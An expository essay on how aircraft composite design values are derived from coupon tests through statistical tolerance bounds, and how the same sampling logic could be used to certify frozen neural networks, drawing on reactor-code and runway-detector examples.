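# Statistical design values for materials as a model for certifying neural networks

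## What design values are and what a learned component is

A design value is the strength, or other property, that an engineer may assume for a material when deciding how thick a part must be. Aircraft makers obtain design values by breaking many small test pieces, called coupons, and using the results to calculate a value that nearly all of the material will exceed. The method matters most for fibre composites, such as carbon fibre set in epoxy resin, because no theory predicts their strength well enough to replace the tests. Trained neural networks present certifying authorities with a similar problem, because engineers can measure how a network performs but cannot derive its performance from its internal structure. This raises the question of whether the procedure that justifies trust in a composite part could also justify trust in a network.

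### A strength that nobody can calculate

Most composite aircraft parts are laminates, which are stacks of thin plies whose fibres run in chosen directions. A laminate usually fails gradually, as the resin cracks between the fibres and the fibres buckle into kinks, until the part gives way. Dávila and Camanho (2003) wrote in a NASA report, *Failure Criteria for FRP Laminates in Plane Stress*, that no single theory accurately predicted failure for all laminates and all kinds of loading. They cited the World-Wide Failure Exercise, in which researchers compared the predictions of competing theories with test results. Most of the theories were off by a significant amount, even for simple laminates that had been studied for forty years. Part of the difficulty is that a ply's strength depends on the plies around it. They constrain it and make it more resistant to cracking, so the strength measured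 on a ply alone does not apply to the same ply inside a laminate.

Engineers therefore measure strength and design around the measurement. Suppose coupons of some laminate break at 600 megapascals (MPa) on average, and the statistics give a design value of 480 MPa. If the stress analysis puts the highest stress in the part at 450 MPa under the design load, the margin of safety is 480/450 − 1, or about 7 percent, and the part passes. If further tests show that heat and moisture reduce the strength by a fifth, the design value drops to 384 MPa and the margin becomes negative. For a simple member in tension, the engineer then has to make it about 17 percent thicker to bring the stress down to the new design value.

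The figure calculated directly from coupon statistics is technically a material allowable. The US Federal Aviation Administration's draft policy *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* defines an allowable as a property of the bulk material and a design value as a property of the finished part. Engineers derive design values from allowables by adjusting for holes, notches, surface finish, temperature, moisture and fluids. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-17-1F*, the 2002 edition of the composites handbook, makes the same distinction. It also cautions that its data come from small specimens, mostly pulled or compressed slowly in one direction, and that the user is responsible for deciding whether the data suit a larger structure under mixed loads.

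*Cutting the Double Loop* (2018), a paper on design optimisation, points out that the single number used to summarise a test programme is itself random, because it depends on which coupons the laboratory happened to break. An engineer who receives only that number also cannot work out how likely the part is to fail. The paper concludes that designing to such a value does not necessarily give a conservative design.

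### The rule, clause by clause

In the US, section 25.613 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs material design values for large transport aeroplanes. The eCFR publishes the short current text under the title *Material strength properties and material design values*.

Under clause (a), material that meets an approved specification must be tested enough to establish design values "on a statistical basis". The specification is as important as the tests because it defines what the maker may sell under the material's name. The FAA's *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), an advisory circular on ways to comply, says the specimens should come from material made by production processes. A designer would learn little about what the factory ships from tests of the best material a laboratory can make.

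The method is based on two pairs of numbers in clause (b). Where the load passes through a single member whose loss would destroy the component's structural integrity, the design value must assure strength with 99 percent probability and 95 percent confidence. For redundant structure, where other members can safely carry a broken member's load, 90 percent probability is enough, again with 95 percent confidence.

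The Department of Defense handbook supplies the names that engineers use for these values:

- **A-basis:** a 95 percent lower confidence bound on the first percentile of a population of measurements. At least 99 percent of the population should exceed it.
- **B-basis:** the same kind of bound on the tenth percentile, so that at least 90 percent of the population should exceed it.
- **S-basis:** usually just the minimum value in a government or industry specification. Its definition attaches no probability and no confidence.

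The two percentages in a basis value do different work. The first, the content, describes the material: what fraction of it is at least this strong. The second, the confidence, describes the method. Writing B for the calculated bound and X for the strength of a random piece, the A-basis condition is

Pr[ Pr(X ≥ B) ≥ 0.99 ] ≥ 0.95,

where the outer probability runs over all the samples a laboratory might have drawn. If many laboratories repeated the whole test programme, at least 95 in 100 would arrive at a value that really does lie below 99 percent of the material. In the common case the bound is the sample mean minus a multiple of the sample standard deviation, with a larger multiple for a smaller sample.

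A piece from the weakest 1 percent fails only if it sits where the stress is highest and the aeroplane meets a load close to its design load, which is rare. An A-basis value therefore does not imply that one part in a hundred will break.

Clause (c) requires designers to consider temperature, moisture and other environmental conditions wherever these significantly affect an essential component within the aeroplane's operating envelope. In its circular, the FAA asks for the extremes, such as a control surface heated on the hottest day by direct sun, reflected sun and a black runway underneath. Clause (d) is empty. Clause (e) permits higher design values through "premium selection", in which the maker tests a specimen of each item before use to confirm that the item is as strong as the design assumes. Clause (f) lets the FAA approve other values. The circular's example is S-basis values, which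 the agency may accept case by case after looking at their source, service record and the application.

### How the rule and its handbooks arose

The handbooks came before the statistics. In their history of the metals handbook, Rice and Rubadue trace it to ANC-5, a 1937 bulletin of an Army, Navy and Commerce committee. The 1938 version also listed properties for wood. ANC-5 became the military handbook MIL-HDBK-5 in 1959 and, under FAA oversight from 2003, the MMPDS Handbook. The composites handbook began with another bulletin in the series, the Defense Department's *Plastics for aircraft*. Its successor was the first MIL-HDBK-17, *Plastics for flight vehicles* (1959), which the US Forest Service's Forest Products Laboratory prepared with a government panel.

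Standard statistical methods for composites arrived in the 1980s. *Statistical Methods for Calculating Material Allowables for MIL-HDBK-17* (Rust, Todt and colleagues, 1989) sets out tests for whether batches come from the same population and a procedure for calculating allowables when they do not. MIL-HDBK-17 is now called the Composite Materials Handbook. CMH-17, the volunteer body behind it, issued the current volume on design and analysis in October 2025.

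According to the FAA's *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003), manufacturers before 1990 had to use the A or B values in the military handbooks unless the agency approved others. The 1990 amendment replaced the handbooks with a required probability and confidence, leaving the test procedures and statistical method open. It also dropped the provision for other approved values, so even a manufacturer using MIL-HDBK-5 needed a special finding of equivalent safety. The 2003 amendment restored that provision as clause (f) and widened clause (c), which had dealt only with temperature under normal operation. It also deleted the old clause on fatigue because another section now covered it. The rotorcraft rule in the eCFR still has the older form and refers designers to "Plastics for Flight Vehicles".

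The 1990 change made the rule more general. The FAA noted that the same probability and confidence levels apply to metals and non-metals. Clause (b) can be applied without knowing why a material breaks.

### A component whose behaviour comes from data

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed non-linear step to the next layer. Before training, the weights are arbitrary. Most certification work considers supervised training, which uses labelled examples, such as camera images with the runway marked. A program runs the network on these examples, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021)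 notes that data essentially determine how a learned component behaves, a role that instructions play in classical software.

A learned component here means a network whose developers freeze the weights before it enters service. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls this "learned AI" and separates it from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. Because a frozen network doesn't change, its test results still describe it a year later, and any retrained version has to go through safety assurance again. Nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps learning, and the FAA regards such systems as a research topic.

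Authorities approve ordinary airborne software differently from composite parts. Copies of a program are identical and do not wear out, so any error is in the design and is present on every aeroplane that uses the program. Testing many copies would therefore reveal no more than testing one. Testers also cannot try every combination of inputs, so authorities examine how the developers produced the code. A hazard assessment determines which of five design assurance levels each item receives, and higher levels require more rigour. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, developers derive detailed requirements from general ones and trace them to the code in both directions. According to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), developers can justify each line of code by pointing to a requirement that it implements.

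Training breaks this chain between the requirements and the written definition of the network, which includes its weights. The program that multiplies and adds is ordinary software, and engineers can trace it to that definition. But according to the FAA, the designer cannot derive the weights from the requirements one level up, or show that the weights cover those requirements. Vidot and colleagues locate the difficulty a step earlier, in writing the requirement at all. No text describes every way a runway can look through a given camera in every weather and light, so developers use millions of images in place of the missing specification. The break also affects failure analysis. Engineers normally list the ways an item can fail and trace each to its effects, but the FAA concedes that a network's anomalous behaviour may not be "identifiable". It suggests extensive stress testing of the network,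 followed by more testing at the system and aircraft levels.

According to the roadmap, conventional assurance assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. That is true for airborne systems and software, but for structures the same agency has for decades accepted design values justified mostly by tests in which many coupons broke above those values.

### The argument by analogy

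Several authors have proposed certifying networks by sampling. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) proposes statistical evidence from a sample that spans the conditions of use, because a network's input space is too large to test completely. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is closer to the materials model. Given a stated failure rate and range of input disturbances, its sampling test determines, with bounded statistical error, whether the network meets its specification, and it does not require inspecting the network's internals. Neither work is modeled on composite allowables, and no published argument appears to use them explicitly as a model. The comparison below therefore combines the literatures on materials and machine-learning assurance.

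The terms correspond roughly as follows.

| Composite part | Learned component |
|---|---|
| Coupon | One test input with a known correct answer |
| Breaking stress | Whether the output is right, or by how much it is wrong |
| Approved material specification | Fixed training data, code and settings |
| Batch | One training run, or a group of inputs collected together |
| Design value | The performance that the system designer may assume |
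| Knockdown factor, a multiplier below 1 for harsher conditions | A reduction for fog, glare or a worn camera |

The material in a composite varies, so each coupon tested is a different piece from the part that flies. A frozen network differs in that all its copies are identical and the variation lies in the inputs. Premium selection under clause (e) therefore serves no purpose for networks, because testing one copy tests them all.

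With that translation, the case for trusting a composite part can be set out as six premises and a conclusion.

1. **The tests measure the property that matters in service.** A coupon pulled to destruction gives a breaking stress, which is the quantity that the stress analysis needs for comparison.
2. **The sample represents service.** The handbook has engineers name the population they are reasoning about, for instance every possible tensile strength measurement on one carbon/epoxy system at room temperature and 95 percent relative humidity.
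3. **The test programme measures differences between production runs.** A batch in the handbook's sense comes from one batch of fibre and one batch of resin, and qualifying a new material means buying several.
4. **Factors drawn from tests cover harsher conditions and long use.** Engineers heat, soak, damage and repeatedly load specimens, and lower the design value by what they find.
5. **The rest of the design tolerates the weak fraction.** A B-basis value concedes that up to a tenth of the material may be weaker, and clause (b) allows this only where other members can take over the load.
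6. **Nothing in service seeks out the untested weak spots, and the item behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.** A gust does not pick the weakest panel, and a laminate does not respond to the presence of a test machine.

**Conclusion:** trust in the part is justified without an understanding of the mechanism by which it fails.

The materials literature documents the first five premises at length. It does not need to cover the sixth, because no laminate could violate it. For networks, the sixth premise has to be argued for, because people can craft inputs to defeat the algorithm. Vidot and colleagues review a body of work on such inputs.

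The fifth premise also becomes more demanding when applied to neural networks. A weak piece of laminate can carry everyday loads and matters only under a rare extreme load. But a network that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs makes those errors in ordinary use, and the surrounding system has to absorb each one as it occurs.

The phrase "without an understanding of the mechanism" in this conclusion is easy to overstate, because composite engineers know a good deal about how laminates fail. Dávila and Camanho went on to derive six failure criteria from the physics of cracks and kinks, and found that they matched experiments well. But engineers don't have a theory good enough to replace the coupons. They use what they know to decide what to test, including the effects of moisture.

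The FAA requires more than good statistics before it accepts an allowable. Under its draft policy on the metals handbook, it accepts A- and B-basis values for conventional metals without further proof because it judges that industry sufficiently understands or controls the specifications, production processes and testing. The FAA notes that the strength of 3D-printed metal and other process-dependent materials can differ between two machines of the same model. The handbook's new C- and D-basis values for such materials are designed to meet the same 99/95 and 90/95 requirements, but a manufacturer must show, generally with its own tests, that its process is stable and its material is equivalent before using them.

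## Tolerance bounds for material strength

Clause (b) of the US rule sets the content and confidence of a design value but does not specify how to calculate it. For composites, the standard calculation comes from the Department of Defense's *Composite Materials Handbook* (2002). It allows first for scatter in the material, then for the small number of coupons.

### From a percentile to a bound

Strength varies from coupon to coupon, so engineers first model it with a probability distribution. If they knew this distribution, the B-basis value would be its tenth percentile and the A-basis value its first. In the handbook's example, strength is normally distributed with a mean of 1000 MPa and a standard deviation of 125 MPa. The tenth percentile is 1000 − 1.282 × 125, or about 840 MPa, because a tenth of any normal distribution lies more than 1.282 standard deviations below the mean. More testing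 would not raise this figure, since it reflects scatter in the material itself.

In practice nobody knows the distribution. A laboratory that breaks ten coupons can only estimate the mean and standard deviation, and a percentile calculated directly from those estimates would be too high about half the time. The second step therefore uses a deliberately lower estimate, calculated so that 95 percent of all possible samples of ten would give a result below the true percentile of 840 MPa.

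For a normal distribution the bound is

B = x̄ − k·s,

where x̄ is the sample mean, s is the sample standard deviation and k is a multiplier that depends on the number of coupons, n. Writing μ and σ for the true mean and standard deviation, k has to satisfy

Pr( x̄ − k·s ≤ μ − 1.282σ ) = 0.95.

Rearranging the inequality and multiplying through by √n/s gives

Pr( [ √n(x̄ − μ)/σ + 1.282√n ] / (s/σ) ≤ k√n ) = 0.95.

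The numerator is a standard normal variable shifted upwards by 1.282√n. The denominator is the ratio of the estimated standard deviation to the true one, and its distribution depends only on n. The quotient has a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality parameter of 1.282√n, so k is the 95th percentile of that distribution divided by √n. For an A-basis value, 2.326 replaces 1.282. Because k does not depend on the unknown μ and σ, the same table of k applies to every material with normally distributed strength.

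The table below gives some of the handbook's multipliers and the bounds they produce for a sample with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Coupons | k, B-basis | B-basis value | k, A-basis | A-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.408 | 66 | 5.741 | 43 |
| 10 | 2.355 | 76 | 3.981 | 60 |
| 18 | 1.974 | 80 | 3.370 | 66 |
| 30 | 1.778 | 82 | 3.064 | 69 |
| 100 | 1.527 | 85 | 2.684 | 73 |
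| 1000 | 1.354 | 86 | 2.430 | 76 |
| Unlimited | 1.282 | 87 | 2.326 | 77 |

Increasing the sample from 5 coupons to 18 raises the B-basis value by 14 units, but increasing it from 18 to 1000 adds only about 6 more.

### How much five coupons can tell

The handbook calculates a B-basis value from five tensile strengths for a composite with all its fibres in one direction: 226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch; 1 ksi is about 6.9 MPa). The mean is 232.6 ksi and the standard deviation is 11.13 ksi. With k = 3.407, the B-basis value is 232.6 − 3.407 × 11.13, or 195 ksi, which is 31 ksi below the strength of the weakest coupon.

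Much of this gap comes from the strongest coupon, which broke at 252 ksi. If it had broken at 232 ksi, the standard deviation would have fallen to 3.1 ksi and the B-basis value would have risen to 218 ksi. This happens because the normal distribution is symmetric, so the formula treats an unusually strong result as evidence that unusually weak ones exist too.

To test how repeatable the 195 ksi value is, the Department of Defense assumed that the true distribution was normal, with a mean of 230 ksi and a standard deviation of 10, and calculated the range of B-basis values that samples of five would give. Another five coupons could easily give a value as low as 180 ksi or as high as 220. A simple tension member sized on the lower value would be 22 percent thicker than one sized on the higher. The true tenth percentile under this assumption is 217 ksi, so 220 would be too high, an error that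 the 95 percent confidence level allows in 5 percent of samples. The laboratory would have no way of noticing, because the samples that give high bounds are the ones whose results happen to lie close together.

Larger samples reduce the problem. On the same assumption, B-basis values from repeated samples have a standard deviation of about 12 ksi with 5 coupons, 4 ksi with 18 and 2 ksi with 55. An A-basis value needs roughly three times as many coupons as a B-basis value to be equally repeatable. Abumeri, Abdi and colleagues list the handbook organisation's sampling requirements in *Cost Effective Computational Approach for Generation of Polymeric Composite Material Allowables*. A B-basis value requires 18 coupons under "reduced" sampling and 55 under "robust" sampling, while an A-basis value requires 55 and 75. The coupons must come from several batches.

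These numbers apply to each property in each environment, so a full programme is expensive. Abumeri and colleagues propose replacing some tests with simulation. They adjust a computer model of the fibres and resin until it reproduces the scatter in simple ply tests, then use it to generate 55 or 75 virtual coupons of more complicated laminates. For one carbon/epoxy material, the simulated ply strengths closely matched the real ones in three of five basic tests. In the other two, the simulated means were 5.5 and 6.3 percent too low until the team corrected them with test data.

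One route they describe feeds the virtual results into the handbook's own statistics program. This is hard to reconcile with the meaning of k. Entering 55 virtual coupons in place of 18 real ones lowers the B-basis k from 1.974 to 1.626, although the laboratory has tested no additional coupons. The extra confidence would be about the computer model, and the evidence that the model resembles the material would still come from the original coupons.

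### Choosing a distribution

The normal formula is correct only if strength is normally distributed. In the 2002 handbook, the analyst first looks for outliers and checks whether results from different batches can be pooled. The analyst then tries three distributions in order: the Weibull, the normal and the lognormal (in which the logarithm of strength is normal). The first one that fits adequately is used. If none does, the analyst has to compute the bound with a method that assumes no particular distribution.

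A distribution fits the data if it passes the Anderson-Darling test, which measures the mismatch between the data and the distribution's best-fitting curve and is sensitive to mismatches in the tails. The analyst uses this measurement to calculate an observed significance level, which is the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the data came from that distribution. The distribution passes if the level is above 0.05.

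The Weibull distribution gives the probability that a coupon breaks at or below stress x as

Pr(X ≤ x) = 1 − exp[ −(x/α)^β ].

In the Weibull distribution, the scale parameter α sets the general level of strength and the shape parameter β sets the scatter, which is smaller when β is larger. The distribution suits a chain, which fails when its weakest link does. The Department of Defense preferred it, even where another distribution fits the data better, because theory supports it for brittle materials such as fibres. The department also cited the "chain-of-bundles" model, which treats a unidirectional composite as a series of short fibre bundles and leads to the same distribution.

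The order can matter a good deal. One of the handbook's worked problems has 30 measurements ranging from 107.8 to 144.4. The Weibull distribution just passes, with a significance level of 0.058, and its estimated parameters are α = 128.39 and β = 15.35. The estimated tenth percentile is α(−ln 0.9)^(1/β), or 110.9. Multiplying this by a correction for sample size, exp[−5.057/(β√30)], gives a B-basis value of 104.4.

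Applying the handbook's normal test to the same 30 measurements gives a significance level of about 0.36, so the normal distribution passes much more comfortably than the Weibull. The normal B-basis value is 109.6, which is 5 units higher than under the preferred Weibull distribution. For an A-basis value, which lies further into the tail, the choice of distribution alone makes a difference of more than 13 units, with 85.3 under the Weibull and 98.8 under the normal.

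CMH-17's *Composite Materials Handbook* (2012) replaced the 2002 edition, and the statistical reports that follow the newer edition start with the normal distribution instead. For example, *Tenax®-E TPWF PEEK-HTA40 E13 3K 5HS Material Allowables Statistical Analysis Report* (Chavez-Salas, 2023) covers a carbon-fibre fabric in a thermoplastic called PEEK. It comes from the National Institute for Aviation Research (NIAR) at Wichita State University, which publishes shared material data for the aircraft industry. The report uses the Weibull or lognormal only if the normal fails the test, and a distribution-free method if all three fail. On the 30 measurements above, that order would select the higher value.

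Passing a goodness-of-fit test is weak evidence that a distribution is the right one. With a few dozen coupons, several distributions usually fit the middle of the data, and hardly any results fall in the tail, where the distributions disagree. The 95 percent confidence in a Weibull or normal bound therefore holds only if the chosen distribution is correct.

### Bounds without a distribution

With enough coupons, an engineer can use one of the test results as the bound without assuming a particular distribution. The lowest result in a sample of n is too high to serve as a B-basis value only if it lies above the true tenth percentile, in which case every coupon in the sample does too. Each coupon has a 0.9 chance of lying above that percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the coupons are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^n.

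This chance must be no more than 5 percent. It is 0.0523 for 28 coupons and 0.0471 for 29, so the lowest of 29 results is a B-basis value. For an A-basis value, 0.99 replaces 0.9. The chance is then 0.05004 for 298 coupons and 0.0495 for 299, so the lowest of 299 results is an A-basis value.

Larger samples allow a less extreme result. The r-th lowest result is a valid B-basis value if the chance of finding fewer than r coupons below the tenth percentile is at most 5 percent:

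Σ C(n, i) · 0.1^i · 0.9^(n−i) ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to r − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i coupons from n. The second-lowest result qualifies from 46 coupons, the third-lowest from 61 and the fifth-lowest from 89.

For smaller samples, the handbook offers the Hanson-Koopmans method as a compromise. It assumes only that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function is concave, a condition that many distributions meet and that composite strengths appear to meet as well. The bound extrapolates below the weakest coupon, using the ratio between it and a result higher up:

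B = x₍r₎ · ( x₍₁₎ / x₍r₎ )^k,

where x₍₁₎ is the lowest result, x₍r₎ is the r-th lowest, and tables give r and k for each sample size. In the handbook's example, 15 compressive strengths fit none of the three standard distributions. The lowest is 114.6 and the eighth-lowest is 133.4, and with k = 1.54 the bound comes out about ten units below the weakest coupon. The A-basis version uses the highest result in place of the r-th. Its k falls as the sample grows and reaches exactly 1 at 299 coupons, at which point the formula returns the lowest result, in agreement with the calculation above.

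Without an assumed distribution, more coupons are needed, most clearly for A-basis values, which take 299 instead of the 55 or 75 in the sampling requirements. The distribution-free argument also still assumes independence. If coupons from one batch tend to be strong or weak together, 29 of them provide less information than 29 independent ones, and powers of 0.9 no longer give the right probabilities. The argument uses only whether each coupon's strength is above or below a threshold, so it can also work for a network whose test results are only right or wrong.

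### What the bound leaves out

A tolerance bound limits how much of the material is weaker than the design value, but not how weak that part is. In another of the handbook's examples, 97 coupons were pulled across the fibres until they failed, and the five lowest failure strains were 1300, 5500, 5500, 5700 and 5900. None of the standard distributions fits these data, so the B-basis value comes from the distribution-free rule, which selects the fifth-lowest of 97 results. That value is 5900, although one coupon failed at less than a quarter of that strain.

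The weakest coupon failed at less than a quarter of that strain. The outlier test flagged it, but the analysts found no cause and kept it, following the handbook's rule. It affected the B-basis value only by counting as one low result. If it had failed at 5400, the B-basis value would still be 5900. A designer who sees only the 5900 cannot tell that one coupon in 97 was far weaker than the rest. For a material with a rare, severe defect, knowing about that coupon could matter more than knowing the exact tenth percentile.

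The confidence level also applies to one property at a time. Chavez-Salas gives basis values for 28 kinds of test, most of them under several conditions. If each bound has a one-in-twenty chance of being too high, an average of one or two bounds would be too high across 28 properties. Most of these errors would probably be small, as in the five-coupon example, where the bound was 220 ksi and the true value was 217.

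Statistics also cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. The Department of Defense states that the chapter's fundamental assumption is that the tests measure the right thing, and this is the first premise in the argument for trusting a composite part.

A less obvious omission is scatter that had no chance to appear in the sample. Manufacturers usually make the material for a qualification programme within two or three weeks, and supposedly separate batches may share some raw ingredients. As Chavez-Salas explains, the coupons then vary less than the material will over years of production, and the basis values come out unrealistically high. The report corrects for this by raising the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

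- If the measured CV is below 4 percent, the analyst uses 6 percent.
- If it is between 4 and 8 percent, the analyst halves it and adds 4 percentage points.
- If it is 8 percent or more, it stays as measured.

Suppose 18 coupons have a mean of 100 and a CV of 3 percent. The B-basis value calculated from the measured CV is 100 − 1.974 × 3, or 94.1. With the modified CV, it is 88.2. The correction is meant to be temporary, and manufacturers may return to the measured CV after testing roughly 8 to 15 production batches. NIAR's programme recommends the modified values where the data suit them, but publishes both and lets the user choose.

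This adjustment is sensible, but the 6 percent minimum reflects what engineers expect of composites in general and could not have been calculated from the 18 coupons. The formal guarantee of 95 percent confidence covers only the material that the sample represents. For later production, the user relies on experience with similar materials.

Chavez-Salas also describes how to get a steadier estimate of scatter from the same tests. The NIAR programme tested the material under four conditions (−65 °F, room temperature, 180 °F dry and 180 °F wet). Dividing each result by the mean for its condition puts all four groups on a common scale centred on 1. If statistical checks show that the groups have similar scatter, the analyst can estimate one standard deviation from all of them together, while each condition keeps its own mean. With 18 coupons per condition, the estimate would use 72 results.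 This would reduce the error in s, which caused most of the instability in the five-coupon example.

### From weak coupons to failed parts

Parts designed to an A-basis value fail far less often than one in a hundred, mainly because loads in service rarely reach the design load. US airworthiness rules define limit load as the highest load expected in service, and ultimate load as limit load multiplied by a safety factor, normally 1.5. Designers size the part so that the stress at ultimate load stays below the A-basis value.

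In the laminate example at the start, the part carries a stress of 450 MPa at ultimate load. At limit load it carries 300 MPa, which is half the strength of an average coupon, and on an ordinary flight it carries even less. A piece slightly weaker than the design value of 480 MPa therefore still has a large reserve. It would break in service only if it were far weaker than the design value or carried a load that the designers did not expect.

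We can use the 30 measurements from earlier to estimate roughly how much the factor of 1.5 reduces the risk of failure. Suppose that the stress at ultimate load equals the first percentile of strength, so that one piece in a hundred would break there. Under the fitted Weibull distribution, reducing the stress by a factor of 1.5 reduces the probability of failure by a factor of 1.5^15.35, or about 500, so roughly one piece in 50,000 would break at limit load. Under the normal distribution fitted to the same data, about 4 in 100 billion would break.

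These two answers differ by a factor of about half a million, although both distributions pass the test of fit. The stresses in question are 63 and 70, but the weakest of the 30 measurements was 107.8, so there are no data near the region where the distributions differ so widely. The factor of 1.5 clearly makes failures from ordinary scatter rare, but a designer cannot establish how rare from the coupons and should distrust any precise probability of failure calculated from them.

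A wing panel contains far more material than a coupon, so it is more likely to have a weak spot. If 100 coupon-sized regions all carried the peak stress, and the weakest one determined the panel's strength, the Weibull estimate of the probability of failure at limit load would rise from one in 50,000 to about one in 500. This model is pessimistic for most laminates, because plies running in other directions can carry load around a weak spot, and the peak stress usually covers a small area.

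The factor of 1.5 also has to cover errors in the predicted loads, the stress analysis and workmanship, so a designer cannot count all of it as a reserve against weak material. Inspection provides some further protection. Manufacturers commonly scan composite parts with ultrasound to find voids and separated plies, and operators check for damage at intervals during service. But a scan does not measure strength, so a part that is weak for some other reason, such as a poor bond between two surfaces in close contact, can pass.

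## Tolerance bounds for a network's test results

A frozen network always gives the same output for the same image, so the randomness in its test results comes only from the choice of inputs. The share of images that it would get wrong in the conditions where it will work is a fixed but unknown number, like the tenth percentile of a material's strength. If testers draw images at random from those conditions, they can bound that share in the same way.

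Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines this failure probability as

p = Σ Pr(x) · w(x), summed over all possible inputs x,

where Pr(x) is how often x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training determines w, while the place and manner of use determine Pr. A network's failure probability can therefore change when an operator moves it to a foggier airport, although its weights stay the same.

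### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor code

Nuclear engineers have calculated tolerance bounds for deterministic computer programs since the end of the 1980s. To get a license for a reactor, its operator has to show, for example, that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below a temperature limit if a cooling pipe broke. A computer code calculates the peak temperature from many inputs whose exact values nobody knows. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, describes how analysts treat the code as a black box. They draw a full set of input values at random, run the code, record the temperature and repeat. They know the equations inside the code but make little or no use of them at this stage.

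The bound comes from Samuel Wilks, who proved in 1941 that ranked results from a sample can serve as tolerance limits whatever the distribution. The argument is the same as the distribution-free one for coupons, except that it gives an upper limit because high values are the dangerous ones here. The highest of n temperatures falls below the 95th percentile only if all n do, which has a probability of 0.95^n. This probability is 0.051 for 58 runs and 0.0485 for 59, so with 59 runs we can be 95 percent confident that the highest result is an upper limit for at least 95 percent of the distribution. Engineers call this a 95/95 limit. The second-highest result can serve as the limit with at least 93 runs, and the third-highest with at least 124.

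The German company GRS brought Wilks' method into reactor safety. A 1989 US rule had required calculated results to meet their limits with "a high level of probability" but gave no number. A guide published that year set the probability at 95 percent and barely mentioned confidence. According to Mendizábal Sanz, regulators began to demand explicit values for both after Wilks' method became popular. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes that popularity to the method's simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation.

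With so few runs, the limit is usually well above the percentile it bounds. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried the 59-run method on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645, and got 2.313, which is 41 percent too high. Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, objected that an analyst who repeats the procedure may well get a higher limit the second time. For two independent sets of 59 runs, the chance of this is one half, by symmetry. Both limits are valid, but an analyst whose first limit came out slightly too high has a reason to run the code again and report the better result. Pal and Makai proposed using the sign test instead, which counts the results on the safe side of the regulatory limit and ignores how far they are from it.

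A 95/95 limit on a code's output bounds the computed temperature, which can differ from the reactor's actual temperature. Mendizábal Sanz writes the true value as the code's result plus a discrepancy, and engineers need experiments to learn about the discrepancy. A network's tester compares each output with a known answer, so the test results already measure the discrepancy if those answers are correct. The US rule excludes some inputs from the random sampling. It requires analysts to examine the plausible range of pipe break sizes without assigning probabilities to them. A certifying authority could treat a network's rare but serious conditions the same way and require a separate bound for each.

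### Counting wrong answers

When a test result is only right or wrong, the standard bound on the failure probability is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a network fails on k of n independent inputs. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 5 percent chance:

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

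If the network makes no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Showing that a failure probability is below p therefore takes about 3/p trials without a failure, which is the zero-failure rule. For 1 percent, the exact number is 299. A distribution-free A-basis value requires the same number of coupons, because a wrong answer has the same role in the calculation as a coupon weaker than the first percentile.

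A tester can allow some failures if the sample is larger. The table shows how many inputs it takes to demonstrate a failure probability below 1 percent, and how often a good network, with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, would pass.

| Failures allowed | Inputs needed | Chance that the good network passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% |

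The zero-failure test needs the fewest inputs, but it rejects this network a quarter of the time, even though the network's failure rate is a tenth of the allowed rate. The tester has to choose the row before seeing any results. Someone who starts with 299 inputs, sees one failure and extends the sample to 473 has given a bad network two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95 percent.

A study of camera-based landing shows how far ordinary test sets fall short of what such targets require. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector built by Xwing, which develops autonomous cargo aircraft. The paper's safety analysis allows the detector to fail in at most one approach in 10,000. Xwing reserved 3,488 real images for certification and withheld them from the developers. Even if the detector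 got every image right and all the images were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/3,488, almost nine times the target.

However, the images came from only nine flights, and images from the same landing resemble each other. If each flight counts as one trial, nine successes show only that the failure probability is below 28 percent.

Durand and colleagues rely instead on an algorithm that picks simulated approaches, concentrates on the boundary between success and failure, and fits a statistical model that is quick to compute to the results. In a demonstration that they deliberately stopped after 33 rounds, the algorithm estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the target. They suggest that an applicant in this position could improve the network or switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway. An estimate from 33 simulated points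 has no guarantee comparable to the Clopper–Pearson bound, because it depends on the fitted model and the realism of the simulator.

### Bounding the size of an error

For the many networks that output a number, Wilks' method can be used directly to bound the error. The largest error in 59 independent tests is a 95/95 upper limit on the error, and the largest in 299 is an upper limit with 99 percent content and 95 percent confidence.

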